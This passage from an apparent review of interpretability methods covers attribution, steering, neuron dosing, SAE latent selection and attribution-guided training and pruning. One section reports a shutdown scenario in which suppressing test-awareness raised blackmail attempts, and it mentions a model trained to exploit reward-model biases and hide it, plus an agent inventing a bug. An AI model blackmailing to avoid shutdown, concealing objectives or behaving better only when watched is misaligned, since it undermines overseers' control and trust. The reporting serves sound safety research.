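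Other behaviour didn't change with the swap. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 had the word "Spanish" in its readout whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model identify the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were the same across eight passages.

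A test on line lengths had a similar result. The model could count the characters in a line when asked, and a swap changed its stated count from 46 to 65. When it continued the text instead, number words were almost absent from the readout, and the same swap did not change where it broke the line. A J-lens vector can therefore control what a model reports about a property without controlling the behaviour that depends on that property.

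### Removing signs of a test

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and has been having an affair. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the readout included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". They removed the vectors for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional", including "scenario" and "simulation", from the middle and later layers and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

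The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or 7%. In most runs, the model still declined and gave ethical reasons. The result suggests that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour. However, the comparison was with an unaltered model, so some of the attempts may have come from the general disturbance of removing vectors. Removing the same number of unrelated vectors would test this.

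Gurnee and colleagues ran another experiment with a better control. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The model then became more honest even when nobody interrupted. On transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. Those vectors probably accounted for most of the improvement, since removing them didn't make the original model less honest. The evidence was less clear on a second benchmark, where the removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the original's from 0.38 to 0.48.

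The lens can also reveal objectives that researchers have planted. One model had learned to exploit the biases of the reward models used in training and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for this model even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a model without the planted objective, and the logit lens didn't find them in the model that had it. But Gurnee and colleagues knew the objective, so they knew which words to count. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would have to recognise the relevant words among many ordinary ones.

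### Missing words and noisy layers

The lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two words that the reader has to put together, and some concepts may have no clear match in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the failed swaps, and they propose ways to build vectors for longer phrases. The readout also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the legs belong to the spider. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

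In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The cause could be the lens, or those layers may not yet contain anything that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and tracked the activation without using the lens. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, where the readouts also become meaningful, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This shows that something changes in the model at that depth, but a better lens might still find content in the earlier layers.

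In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to attribute at least part of the noise to the lens. They compare the average Jacobian with the linear prediction of the final-layer vectors that has the smallest average squared error. The two have the same slope if the activations follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, but can differ otherwise.

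For example, let f(h) = h², whose slope at any point is 2h. If h is normal with a mean and variance of 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 2. If h has an exponential distribution with the same mean and variance, the average slope is still 2, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 4. Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, so the J-lens can differ from the best linear readout. Even the best linear readout has some error, because a straight line can't fit a curve exactly.

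Yan and colleagues estimated both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink as the source layer gets closer to the output. This is consistent with the noise in early layers, which are followed by many nonlinear steps. Their formula for the total error is only a rough guide, because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the slope. That is valid only if the activations have been rescaled to be uncorrelated with unit variance.

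They also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average, using the squared size of the pair's Jacobian, which they call its energy. A small share of pairs had most of the energy. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one just after it, where the model is preparing the next token. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. A few strong connections can therefore outweigh thousands of weak ones in the J-lens.

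Yan and colleagues report that the lens became much better at reading out correct intermediate concepts when they kept only the 10–20% of positions with the highest energy. They also tried to separate its two uses, predicting the next few tokens and revealing concepts, by including or excluding the Jacobians that link a position to itself, but the two abilities tended to improve or decline together.

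## Does a high score mean that changing a part will control the behaviour?

Someone who wants to control a model by changing one neuron or SAE latent needs to know whether that part caused the output, whether it could cause the output if pushed, and whether it can be pushed that far without ruining the text. Suppose a model answers in French, and two latents are candidates for the cause:

| Latent | Activation above baseline | Gradient | Contribution | Predicted effect of raising it by 4 |
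|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

Latent A contributed to this answer and the inactive latent B didn't, but a small increase in B would raise the target more. This is why Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise using attribution to explain behaviour and plain gradients to steer it. However, raising a latent by 4 may be too large a change for the gradient to predict the effect, and the table doesn't show whether the model would still write sensible sentences afterwards.

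### A slope of zero and a large effect

Let t be how far we push a neuron, and suppose the probability of some behaviour is

f(t) = σ(4t² − 4)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At t = 0, the probability is 0.018 and the slope is exactly zero, so the gradient predicts that pushing the neuron will do nothing. But at t = 1.5, the probability is 0.993.

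Switching the target from the probability to the logit doesn't help, because the slope of 4t² − 4 is also zero at t = 0. Adding the second derivative, as Zhang and Wang did for attribution patching, increases the predicted rise from zero to only 0.16, when the actual rise is 0.975. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1.5 would give the right answer, but only because we chose 1.5 as the end of the path. The path normally ends at the neuron's actual activation. If that activation and the baseline are both 0, the path has no length and the score is zero.

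The slope depends on the starting value of t. At t = 1, the probability is 0.5 and the slope is 2. This neuron can therefore get a high gradient score on a prompt where the two behaviours are about equally likely, but a low one on a prompt where one of them is very unlikely.

### How far can one neuron be pushed?

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, looks for neurons that control a behaviour and measures how large a push they need. A feed-forward neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector v to the residual stream. Liu adds t × v to the stream vector r and compares the dose t with

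B = |r| / |v|

which is the dose that makes the added vector as long as r. If r has a length of 100 and v has a length of 2, B is 50.

Because of normalisation, later layers respond only to the stream's direction. Since v is usually almost at right angles to r, the dose turns the stream towards v until the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²), where g = t / B

A cosine of 0 means that the dose had no effect, and a cosine near 1 means that later layers receive almost only v. A dose of B gives a cosine of 0.71.

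As the dose rises, the behaviour may change, and eventually the text collapses into repetition or nonsense. The neuron is useful for steering only if the behaviour changes first. Liu reports these cosines for language and arithmetic:

| Neuron | Effect | Behaviour changes at | Text collapses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 25, Qwen3-4B | English answers become Chinese | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Layer 16, Qwen3.5-2B | Addition becomes multiplication | 0.31 | 0.84 |
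| Layer 19, Llama-3.1-8B | Addition becomes multiplication | 0.3–0.4 | 0.84 |

If B is 50, the language neuron works at doses from about 17 to 77. A researcher who tested only a dose of 10 would conclude that the neuron does nothing, and one who tested only a dose of 100 would conclude that it only destroys the text.

Changing the language neuron switched the answer to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, and still did so when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. For both this neuron and the one in Llama, Liu tested ten random neurons from the same layer with similar values of B. None of them changed the behaviour, and the models kept writing fluent English or correct sums. The effects therefore come from these particular neurons, not from disturbing the layer in general.

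The usable range varies between models. In seven of the eight models that Liu tested, text collapsed at an average dose of about 1.4 to 1.8 times B. In Gemma-3-4B, it collapsed at 0.31 times B (a cosine of about 0.30). In the other models, the language and arithmetic neurons only begin to work at roughly that dose.

### Why the gradient missed these neurons

The language neuron was in the bottom few per cent when Liu ranked neurons by gradient, and the arithmetic neuron in Llama came last in a pool of 61. In a comparison on another behaviour, the 20 neurons with the highest gradients included none of the four known to control it. A screen that used only forward passes found all four by selecting neurons whose activations differ between contrasting prompts, then filtering out those likely to make the text collapse.

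Liu gives two reasons for the failure. The simpler is that the gradient depends on the length of v. Doubling the length doubles the gradient but halves B, so the neuron breaks the text at half the dose and can turn the stream no further than before. Multiplying each gradient by B would remove this bias. The other is the problem of zero slope. According to Liu, the controlling neurons write in directions that hardly affect the next token at first, and later layers amplify the change only when it is large enough. When Liu ranked neurons by curvature, the second derivative along v, the arithmetic neuron came first in its pool. But ranking 200 neurons this way also turned up neurons that did nothing, so curvature may help explain a known neuron's effect without being a good way to find new ones.

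The choice of target probably matters too. No prompt switched to multiplication within the first six generated tokens at any dose, and the product first appeared at the eighth token. A gradient for the next token is unlikely to detect such a delayed effect, although a gradient for the log-probability of the whole answer might. A delayed effect can't explain the result for the language neuron, which changed the first token. Liu limits the claim to local next-token gradients and doesn't extend it to IG.

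*Leverage Is Not Reach* is a single-author preprint, and Liu chose the neurons to illustrate the theory. Most of them were found with the same kind of forward-only screen, so the list would leave out neurons that only a gradient could find. Testing which method recovers known neurons therefore probably favours the screen. Liu also tested the neurons with the highest gradient scores and found that most had no effect, which is better evidence. But those scores didn't multiply the gradient by the activation, so this tested sensitivity scores, not contribution scores.

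There is less evidence that the theory can predict control. Liu concedes that the rule is close to a definition: control is possible when the behaviour changes before the text collapses. A real test therefore requires forecasting whether this will happen before pushing the neuron. The forecast was right for 11 of 15 held-out neurons, all related to safety, whereas always guessing that control was possible would have been right for 10. Liu had more success predicting the cosine at which text collapses, with an average error of 0.14, but the cosine at which behaviour changes still has to come from experiments. Measuring doses relative to B is still worthwhile because it makes results for different neurons in one model comparable.

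### Response times influence

An experimenter may already have a vector that changes the output and want to know which latents carry the effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* presents a method for this called steering attribution. In the paper's main experiment, researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Let s be the strength of the injection, L the target (such as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No") and A the activation of a latent in a later layer. By the chain rule, the effect of s on L is the sum over latents of

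(∂A/∂s) × (∂L/∂A)

plus a term for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The first factor is the latent's response to the injection, and the second is its influence on the output. Here is an invented example:

| Latent | Response | Influence | Steering attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Surprise | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The food latent responds most, but later layers don't use it because food is irrelevant to the question. The latent for yes-or-no questions has the most influence, but it depends on the wording of the prompt and hardly responds to the injection. Ranking by response or influence alone would miss the latent that carries most of the effect. The sum must also cover a set of latents that every path crosses exactly once, such as all the latents in one layer of the residual stream. Adding latents from several layers would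 count the same effect more than once.

The researchers found a mismatch of this kind when they trained a vector to make the model better at detecting injections. The latents most closely aligned with the vector represented function words and punctuation. But among the output words the vector promoted, "YES" became prominent in the middle layers.

Both factors can change as the injection gets stronger, so the paper also uses an integrated version. It adds up the products over all strengths from zero to the one used, then divides by the total change in L. This would capture an effect like f(t) above if the chosen strength is large enough to produce it. Each step takes about as much computation as four forward passes, however many latents there are, so 20 steps take about as much as 80 passes.

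A simpler score multiplies each latent's activation by its direct effect on the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, ignoring any effect through later layers. The researchers used it to select the 200 latents that most favoured "Yes" and the 200 that most favoured "No". Returning the "No" latents to their activations without the injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, but doing the same to the "Yes" latents made no meaningful difference, despite their high scores. The injection seems to work mainly by switching off latents that otherwise make the model answer "No".

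The top "No" latent was also prominent when the researchers applied steering attribution to "bread". They developed the method to validate a circuit they had already found, so this agreement doesn't show how well it would find an unknown one.

Sometimes no small set of parts controls a behaviour. The "No" latents switch off because of earlier latents that respond to the injection, and reducing detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required ablating 441,000 of these earlier latents. Each one could have an accurate score and still be useless for steering on its own.

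The trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without causing false alarms, but it also had side effects that a test for repetitive text would miss. In a separate test, where hints in the prompt changed the model's answers to MMLU questions, the model mentioned the hint in 21.5% of cases, down from 37.5%. Its responses were also about half as long. CAA's large loss on MMLU in the GrAInS experiments is another side effect that only a targeted test would reveal.

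### Detecting a concept and producing it

A latent may be active whenever the text mentions hair without making the model write about hair. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure these two roles separately. They first apply the logit lens to the latent's direction, which gives a list of the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then compute two scores:

- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list.
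- The output score measures what happens when they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is roughly the resulting probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, with a small adjustment for rank.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B, active on words like "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Pushing it moderately didn't bring the concept into the text, and pushing it hard made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A latent for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Pushing it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

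Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, and in the last third the pattern reversed. The few latents that scored high on both often produced associated words, such as "lenses" for a latent whose top token was "contact".

The output score measures the effect of one large change to a latent, so it can detect effects that a gradient would miss. It takes one forward pass per latent. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the score and the test are both based on the same tokens.

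A better test is AxBench, a steering benchmark that also grades fluency and whether the text follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report that filtering makes SAE steering two to three times better, but that figure compares their filtered results with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 for layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and 0.140 for layer 31. When they ran the benchmark themselves without filtering, they got 0.293 and 0.387. Requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised these to 0.546 and 0.470, gains of 86% and 21%. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 on both layers. The comparison with other methods isn't quite fair, because the filter discards concepts whose latents score poorly, while the published results for those methods cover all the concepts.

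### When does attribution help with steering?

Gradient scores have still done better than activation alone in some steering experiments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's shortlist contained more latents that could steer the model than a list based on activation differences did. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared gradient × activation with average activation as ways to choose latents in layer 9 of Gemma-2 9B. They gave the model passages with questions and kept only the questions it answered correctly.

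In one test, they set the highest-scoring latents to zero. In the other, they replaced them with the highest-scoring latents from a different question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer that question instead. These are the percentages of exact answers with ten latents:

| Latents chosen by | Original answer survives zeroing | Model answers the other question |
|---|---|---|
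| Average activation | 91.81 | 4.59 |
| Gradient × activation | 51.21 | 7.99 |

Gradient × activation did better in both tests, but was much better at finding what an answer depended on than at producing a different answer. Zeroing ten latents destroyed almost half of the answers, while replacing them produced the intended answer only 8% of the time. A plausible explanation is that an answer breaks if any essential piece is missing, so producing a new one requires all of its pieces. Replacing 30 latents lowered the success rate to 3.59%, which Shu and colleagues attribute to less coherent output.

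These results are compatible with Liu's because the model's initial behaviour was different in the two experiments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used prompts where the model already misbehaved some of the time, which is like starting at t = 1 in the earlier example, where the slope is steep. Liu's language neuron had to produce Chinese from prompts that normally lead to English, which is more like starting at t = 0. Subtracting an active latent is also close to the change that an attribution score estimates, whereas adding a latent to a model that doesn't show the behaviour can move the model into a range where the gradient provides no information.

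The alternatives to gradient-based attribution also differed. Average activation is a weak alternative, as it was in Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons. The activation differences in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's study could reflect anything that fine-tuning had changed. Liu's screen compared prompts chosen to isolate one behaviour, then filtered the results. None of these studies tested gradient × activation against a screen like Liu's, so we don't know which produces the better shortlist.

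Ranking latents by how much their activations differ between contrasting texts can also be misleading. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, kept the top 50 latents from such a ranking and added 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the top 100 latents. A few would be expected to do so by luck, but the paper also offers a plausible explanation. An SAE can split one concept into several similar latents, which may steer about equally well even though only some of them have high scores. With one scoring method, adding latents similar to the top-ranked ones raised the success rate for detoxification from 80.80% to 85.30% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 73.77% to 73.79% on Gemma-2-2B.

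Gradient × activation has the same weakness. If one of two nearly identical latents is active and the other isn't, the inactive one gets a score of zero, although pushing either would have almost the same effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's version, which ignores the SAE's encoder, gives both latents similar scores. This helps when choosing which latent to push, but it is a drawback when explaining an output.

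The candidates from any of these rankings therefore need a follow-up test that steers with each one at several strengths and checks both the behaviour and the quality of the text. Testing 100 latents at five strengths on 50 prompts means generating 25,000 answers. Testing all two million latents in an SAE of the size that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use would mean generating 500 million.

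## Can attributions be used to train or shrink a model?

A steering vector works only while the software is adding it. Attributions can also guide permanent changes to the weights, either by training them or by deleting some. In training, the scores can be part of the loss, so that training changes them, or they can determine how much each token counts.

### Penalising gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, wanted to stop classifiers from relying on inputs that they should ignore. They cite a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because the patients with asthma in its data had received better care. Their method is to mark such inputs as irrelevant and penalise the gradient there:

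loss = prediction error + λ × Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log pₙₖ)²

Aₙ_d is 1 if someone has marked input d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. pₙₖ is the probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full loss also has a standard penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues shrink the irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging the relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant input's gradient should be. Even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the model is confident.

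In the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient of f with respect to x₂ is w₂. If x₂ is marked as irrelevant, we can penalise the square of this gradient. The penalty is λw₂² and its derivative with respect to w₂ is 2λw₂, so training pushes w₂ towards zero. In a deep network, a backward pass computes the gradient for x₂, which depends on weights in every layer. Training needs the derivative of that gradient with respect to each weight, so the software has to backpropagate through the backward pass. This takes more time and memory than ordinary training.

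Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they worked best in practice. One likely reason is that a penalty on the gradient of the probability shrinks when the model becomes more confident, even if it still relies on the irrelevant input. With two classes and a probability of p, that gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts it by about 90% even if the logit difference depends on the irrelevant input as much as before. For the sum of the two log-probabilities, the factor is 1 − 2p, which goes from −0.8 to −0.98 over the same range, so the added confidence doesn't shrink the penalty.

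In their simplest experiment, a network sorted small images into two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other, neither was true. Either rule was therefore enough to classify every image. With ordinary training the network always learned the corner rule, but penalising its gradients at the corners made it learn the other one. Marking the corners for this penalty in 50 images, 0.2% of the data, was enough if every training batch included some of them.

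### Can a model satisfy the penalty without changing?

The penalty applies only to the slope at the training examples. Suppose an irrelevant input is always 0 or 1, and the model computes

h(x) = 3x² − 2x³

The output goes from 0 to 1 as x does, so the model relies on x completely. But the slope is 6x − 6x², which is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero too. The risk seems greater for text than for photographs, because token embeddings are isolated points and the model's output could have zero slope at each of them.

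In 2020, Wang and colleagues showed that a language model can have misleading gradients while its predictions stay nearly unchanged, but they trained BERT specifically to do this. A gradient penalty has no such objective, and training may more easily lead a network to stop using an input than to keep using it while making the output flat around every example.

Ross and colleagues' results suggest that their networks did stop using the penalised pixels. When they penalised both the corners and the top-middle pixels, accuracy fell to chance. A network that could still use either rule without its attributions showing it would have stayed accurate. They caution that this result may be misleading because the penalty had to be very strong and may have prevented the network from learning anything.

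Better evidence comes from changing the irrelevant input at test time. In one dataset of handwritten digits, the shade of a grey patch in the corner revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty solved this problem, which it couldn't have done if the network had still relied on the patch.

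These networks had two small hidden layers, so they are weak evidence of how a large language model would behave. When using a gradient penalty on a large model, it is safer to replace the penalised tokens in new texts and see whether the output changes than to rely on a low gradient.

### Weighting tokens in reinforcement learning

*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses attribution scores without training the model to change them. It applies them to reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a model makes several attempts at each problem and software checks the final answers. Under GRPO, a common training algorithm, the "advantage" of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward across all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then uses the same advantage to make every token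 in an attempt more or less likely, whether it was a crucial step or a filler word.

GRAIL multiplies the advantage by a separate weight for each token. Let L be the negative log-probability of the final answer that the model wrote, right or wrong. A token's score sₜ is the length of the vector produced by multiplying its embedding and the gradient of L entry by entry. The weight is

wₜ = 1 + 0.5 × (log sₜ − μ) / σ

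where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-scores in that attempt. GRAIL limits the weights to between 0.5 and 5. In a wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.25, a token one standard deviation above the mean has a weight of 1.5 and an adjusted advantage of −0.375. A token two standard deviations below gets the minimum weight and −0.125. Like the gradient norm, the score has no sign.

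The reward and the sampling stay the same. The software treats the weights as constants, so it doesn't have to differentiate a gradient, and the loss doesn't directly favour any particular scores. This removes the most obvious pressure to distort the scores, though Pala and colleagues don't test whether the scores stay faithful as the model changes.

They trained five models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the average accuracies:

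| Model | GRPO | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.20 | 58.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.72 | 62.04 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 19.27 | 22.88 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 23.00 | 26.82 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.18 | 50.73 |

The average gain was 3.6 percentage points, and the share of problems solved at least once in three tries rose by 3.05 points. OAR-G, a competing method that finds influential tokens by adding noise to the embeddings, scored 57.39 on the smaller Qwen model and 55.75 on the larger one.

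The Qwen figures in the table match those for a variant that reweights only the wrong attempts. Reweighting all attempts, as the method is defined, gained 2.95 points on Qwen3-4B and only 1.07 on Qwen3-8B. Pala and colleagues list one random seed, and their significance test treats 30 pairs of scores as independent although they come from only five pairs of training runs. Nearly half of the gain on Qwen3-8B comes from AIME 2024, where 11 points equals 10 answers out of 90.

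GRAIL also gives final-answer tokens the maximum weight of 5, whatever their scores. A reasoning token would need a score eight standard deviations above the mean to match that, so some of the gain could come from emphasising the answer. An experiment with Qwen3-4B suggests that the scores matter too. Taking the gradient at the second-to-last layer instead of at the embeddings lowered accuracy from 58.15 to 53.41, below GRPO's, though the answer tokens presumably kept the same weight. Shuffling the weights among the reasoning tokens would test this more directly.

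### Removing the least relevant weights

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights or larger parts. To prune by attribution, one scores the parts on a set of reference texts and removes those with the lowest scores. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) did this with neurons, separately for each task and without retraining. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use relevance propagation to score individual weights. If aᵢ is the activation that a weight multiplies, zⱼ the output it feeds and Rⱼ that output's relevance, the weight's score is the average over the reference texts of

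aᵢwᵢⱼ × Rⱼ / zⱼ

Wanda, a simpler criterion, multiplies the size of the weight by the overall size of its input activation. It needs no backward pass. Hatefi and colleagues removed half of the weights with each method and measured average accuracy on seven tasks:

| Method | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 48.74 | 59.67 | 63.91 |
| Smallest weights removed | 41.38 | 51.26 | 38.77 |
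| Wanda | 45.46 | 55.92 | 57.07 |
| LRP | 44.71 | 54.72 | 55.18 |

LRP is much better than removing the smallest weights but slightly worse than Wanda. The formulas show why LRP and Wanda are so close. Hatefi and colleagues ranked each weight only against others that feed the same output. On a single token, Rⱼ / zⱼ is the same for all of these weights, so LRP and Wanda both rank them by the size of aᵢwᵢⱼ. Their rankings differ only because they combine tokens differently.

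LRP improved with more reference texts. Using 8,192 instead of 128 lowered TinyLlama's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 11.85 to 11.35, compared with 11.52 for Wanda. LRP takes about five seconds per text, so scoring 8,192 would take over 11 hours, while Wanda needs about two minutes for 128. LRP also used about 60 GB of memory per text, compared with about 5 GB for Wanda.

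Hatefi and colleagues tabulate accuracy only at 50% sparsity, the share of weights removed, and report that higher rates damage the models badly. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, tested lower rates. Their method, CAP, doesn't use gradients. It masks each attention head in turn, measures the increase in loss, and protects the weights of heads with large effects. These are some of its accuracies with Llama-3-8B:

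| Sparsity | Test | Wanda | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GSM8K (mathematics) | 59.5 | 71.5 |
| 10% | StrategyQA (common sense) | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| 10% | ARC-Challenge (science) | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| 20% | GSM8K (mathematics) | 72.1 | 65.4 |
| 20% | ARC-Challenge (science) | 43.9 | 70.8 |

CAP usually did better, but Wanda's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 12.6 points when it removed twice as many weights. This strange result makes differences of that size hard to trust. Sheth and colleagues say that CAP suffers at 50% sparsity because it scores feed-forward blocks crudely, based on the attention heads in the same layer.

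### Removing whole blocks

Removing a transformer block speeds up a model without special software. A common criterion for choosing which blocks to remove is Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving the block. A block that barely changes the direction of the residual stream gets a low score, even if later blocks amplify the change.

Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, multiply both vectors by the averaged Jacobian from Anthropic's J-lens before comparing them. Suppose a block turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.2), and later layers amplify the second entry tenfold. The ordinary score is 0.02, but the vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 2) after the multiplication, and the score rises to 0.55. The table shows average accuracy after removing eight blocks:

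| Score | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 58.1 | 55.7 | 60.0 |
| Block Influence | 38.2 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| Size of the change after the Jacobian | 29.1 | 25.0 | 28.8 |
| Block Influence after the Jacobian | 44.7 | 37.9 | 50.6 |

The Jacobian helps when it corrects the angle, but scoring blocks only by the size of the transformed change is worse than not using the Jacobian at all. The size-only score selected early blocks for removal, which can severely damage the model. The J-lens is also noisiest in early layers. Even the best score left Qwen and Llama 13 to 18 points below the unpruned models.

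### Which tokens should the score explain?

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that the final answer can be a bad attribution target for a model that reasons before answering. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so the model predicts it with near certainty and removing an attention head hardly changes the loss.

Mishra scored attention heads by ablation, with either the answer or the reasoning as the target, and removed the lowest-scoring 12–13% from two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K was 27.6 and 32.2 points lower with the answer as the target than with the reasoning. Results for two 7-billion-parameter models varied too much between runs to show which target was better.

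Mishra also computed scores from the answer with the reasoning deleted. This made the answer much harder to predict, but pruning with those scores went about as badly, so near-certainty about the answer can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that the pruned model has to write the reasoning itself, and only scores computed from the reasoning measure which heads it needs for that.

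GRAIL also uses the final answer as its target. Standardising the scores corrects for their small size, but the highest score could still go to a sentence that repeats the answer instead of the step that produced it. GRAIL's weights do peak near the start and end of the reasoning. Mishra tested heads, not tokens, so this is only a reason to check which tokens GRAIL weights most heavily.

### Removing an unwanted behaviour

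Pruning can also target the parts behind a particular fault. Hatefi and colleagues score each part on general text and on prompts that trigger the fault, subtract the second score from the first, and remove the parts with the lowest results. A neuron with scores of 0.1 and 0.6 gets −0.5, so they remove it before one with scores of 0.7 and 0.8, which gets −0.1. The second neuron is more relevant to the fault, but it also matters much more for general text.

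They tried this on OPT-125M, a very small model. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, made its responses to 93 prompts less toxic on average, and removing about 7,000 weights reduced repetition on 53 others. Perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed. LRP worked better than Wanda or plain gradients for reducing both toxicity and repetition.

However, the response-by-response results come from the same prompts that Hatefi and colleagues used to choose what to remove. They had picked the toxic prompts because the model's responses scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity, so almost any change to the model would probably lower the average. LRP did better than the other methods, which suggests that its scores helped, but removing 100 random neurons for comparison would show how much. Lemoi and colleagues cite a May 2026 revision of the paper whose title no longer includes "compression"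 and refers to "small-scale LLMs".

The choice of neurons may also depend heavily on the prompts. In one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, Mishra compared importance rankings from two halves of the data. The correlation was 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. Those rankings measured importance for reasoning, not toxicity, but it would be easy to score the neurons here on a second set of toxic prompts and check whether the same 100 are chosen.
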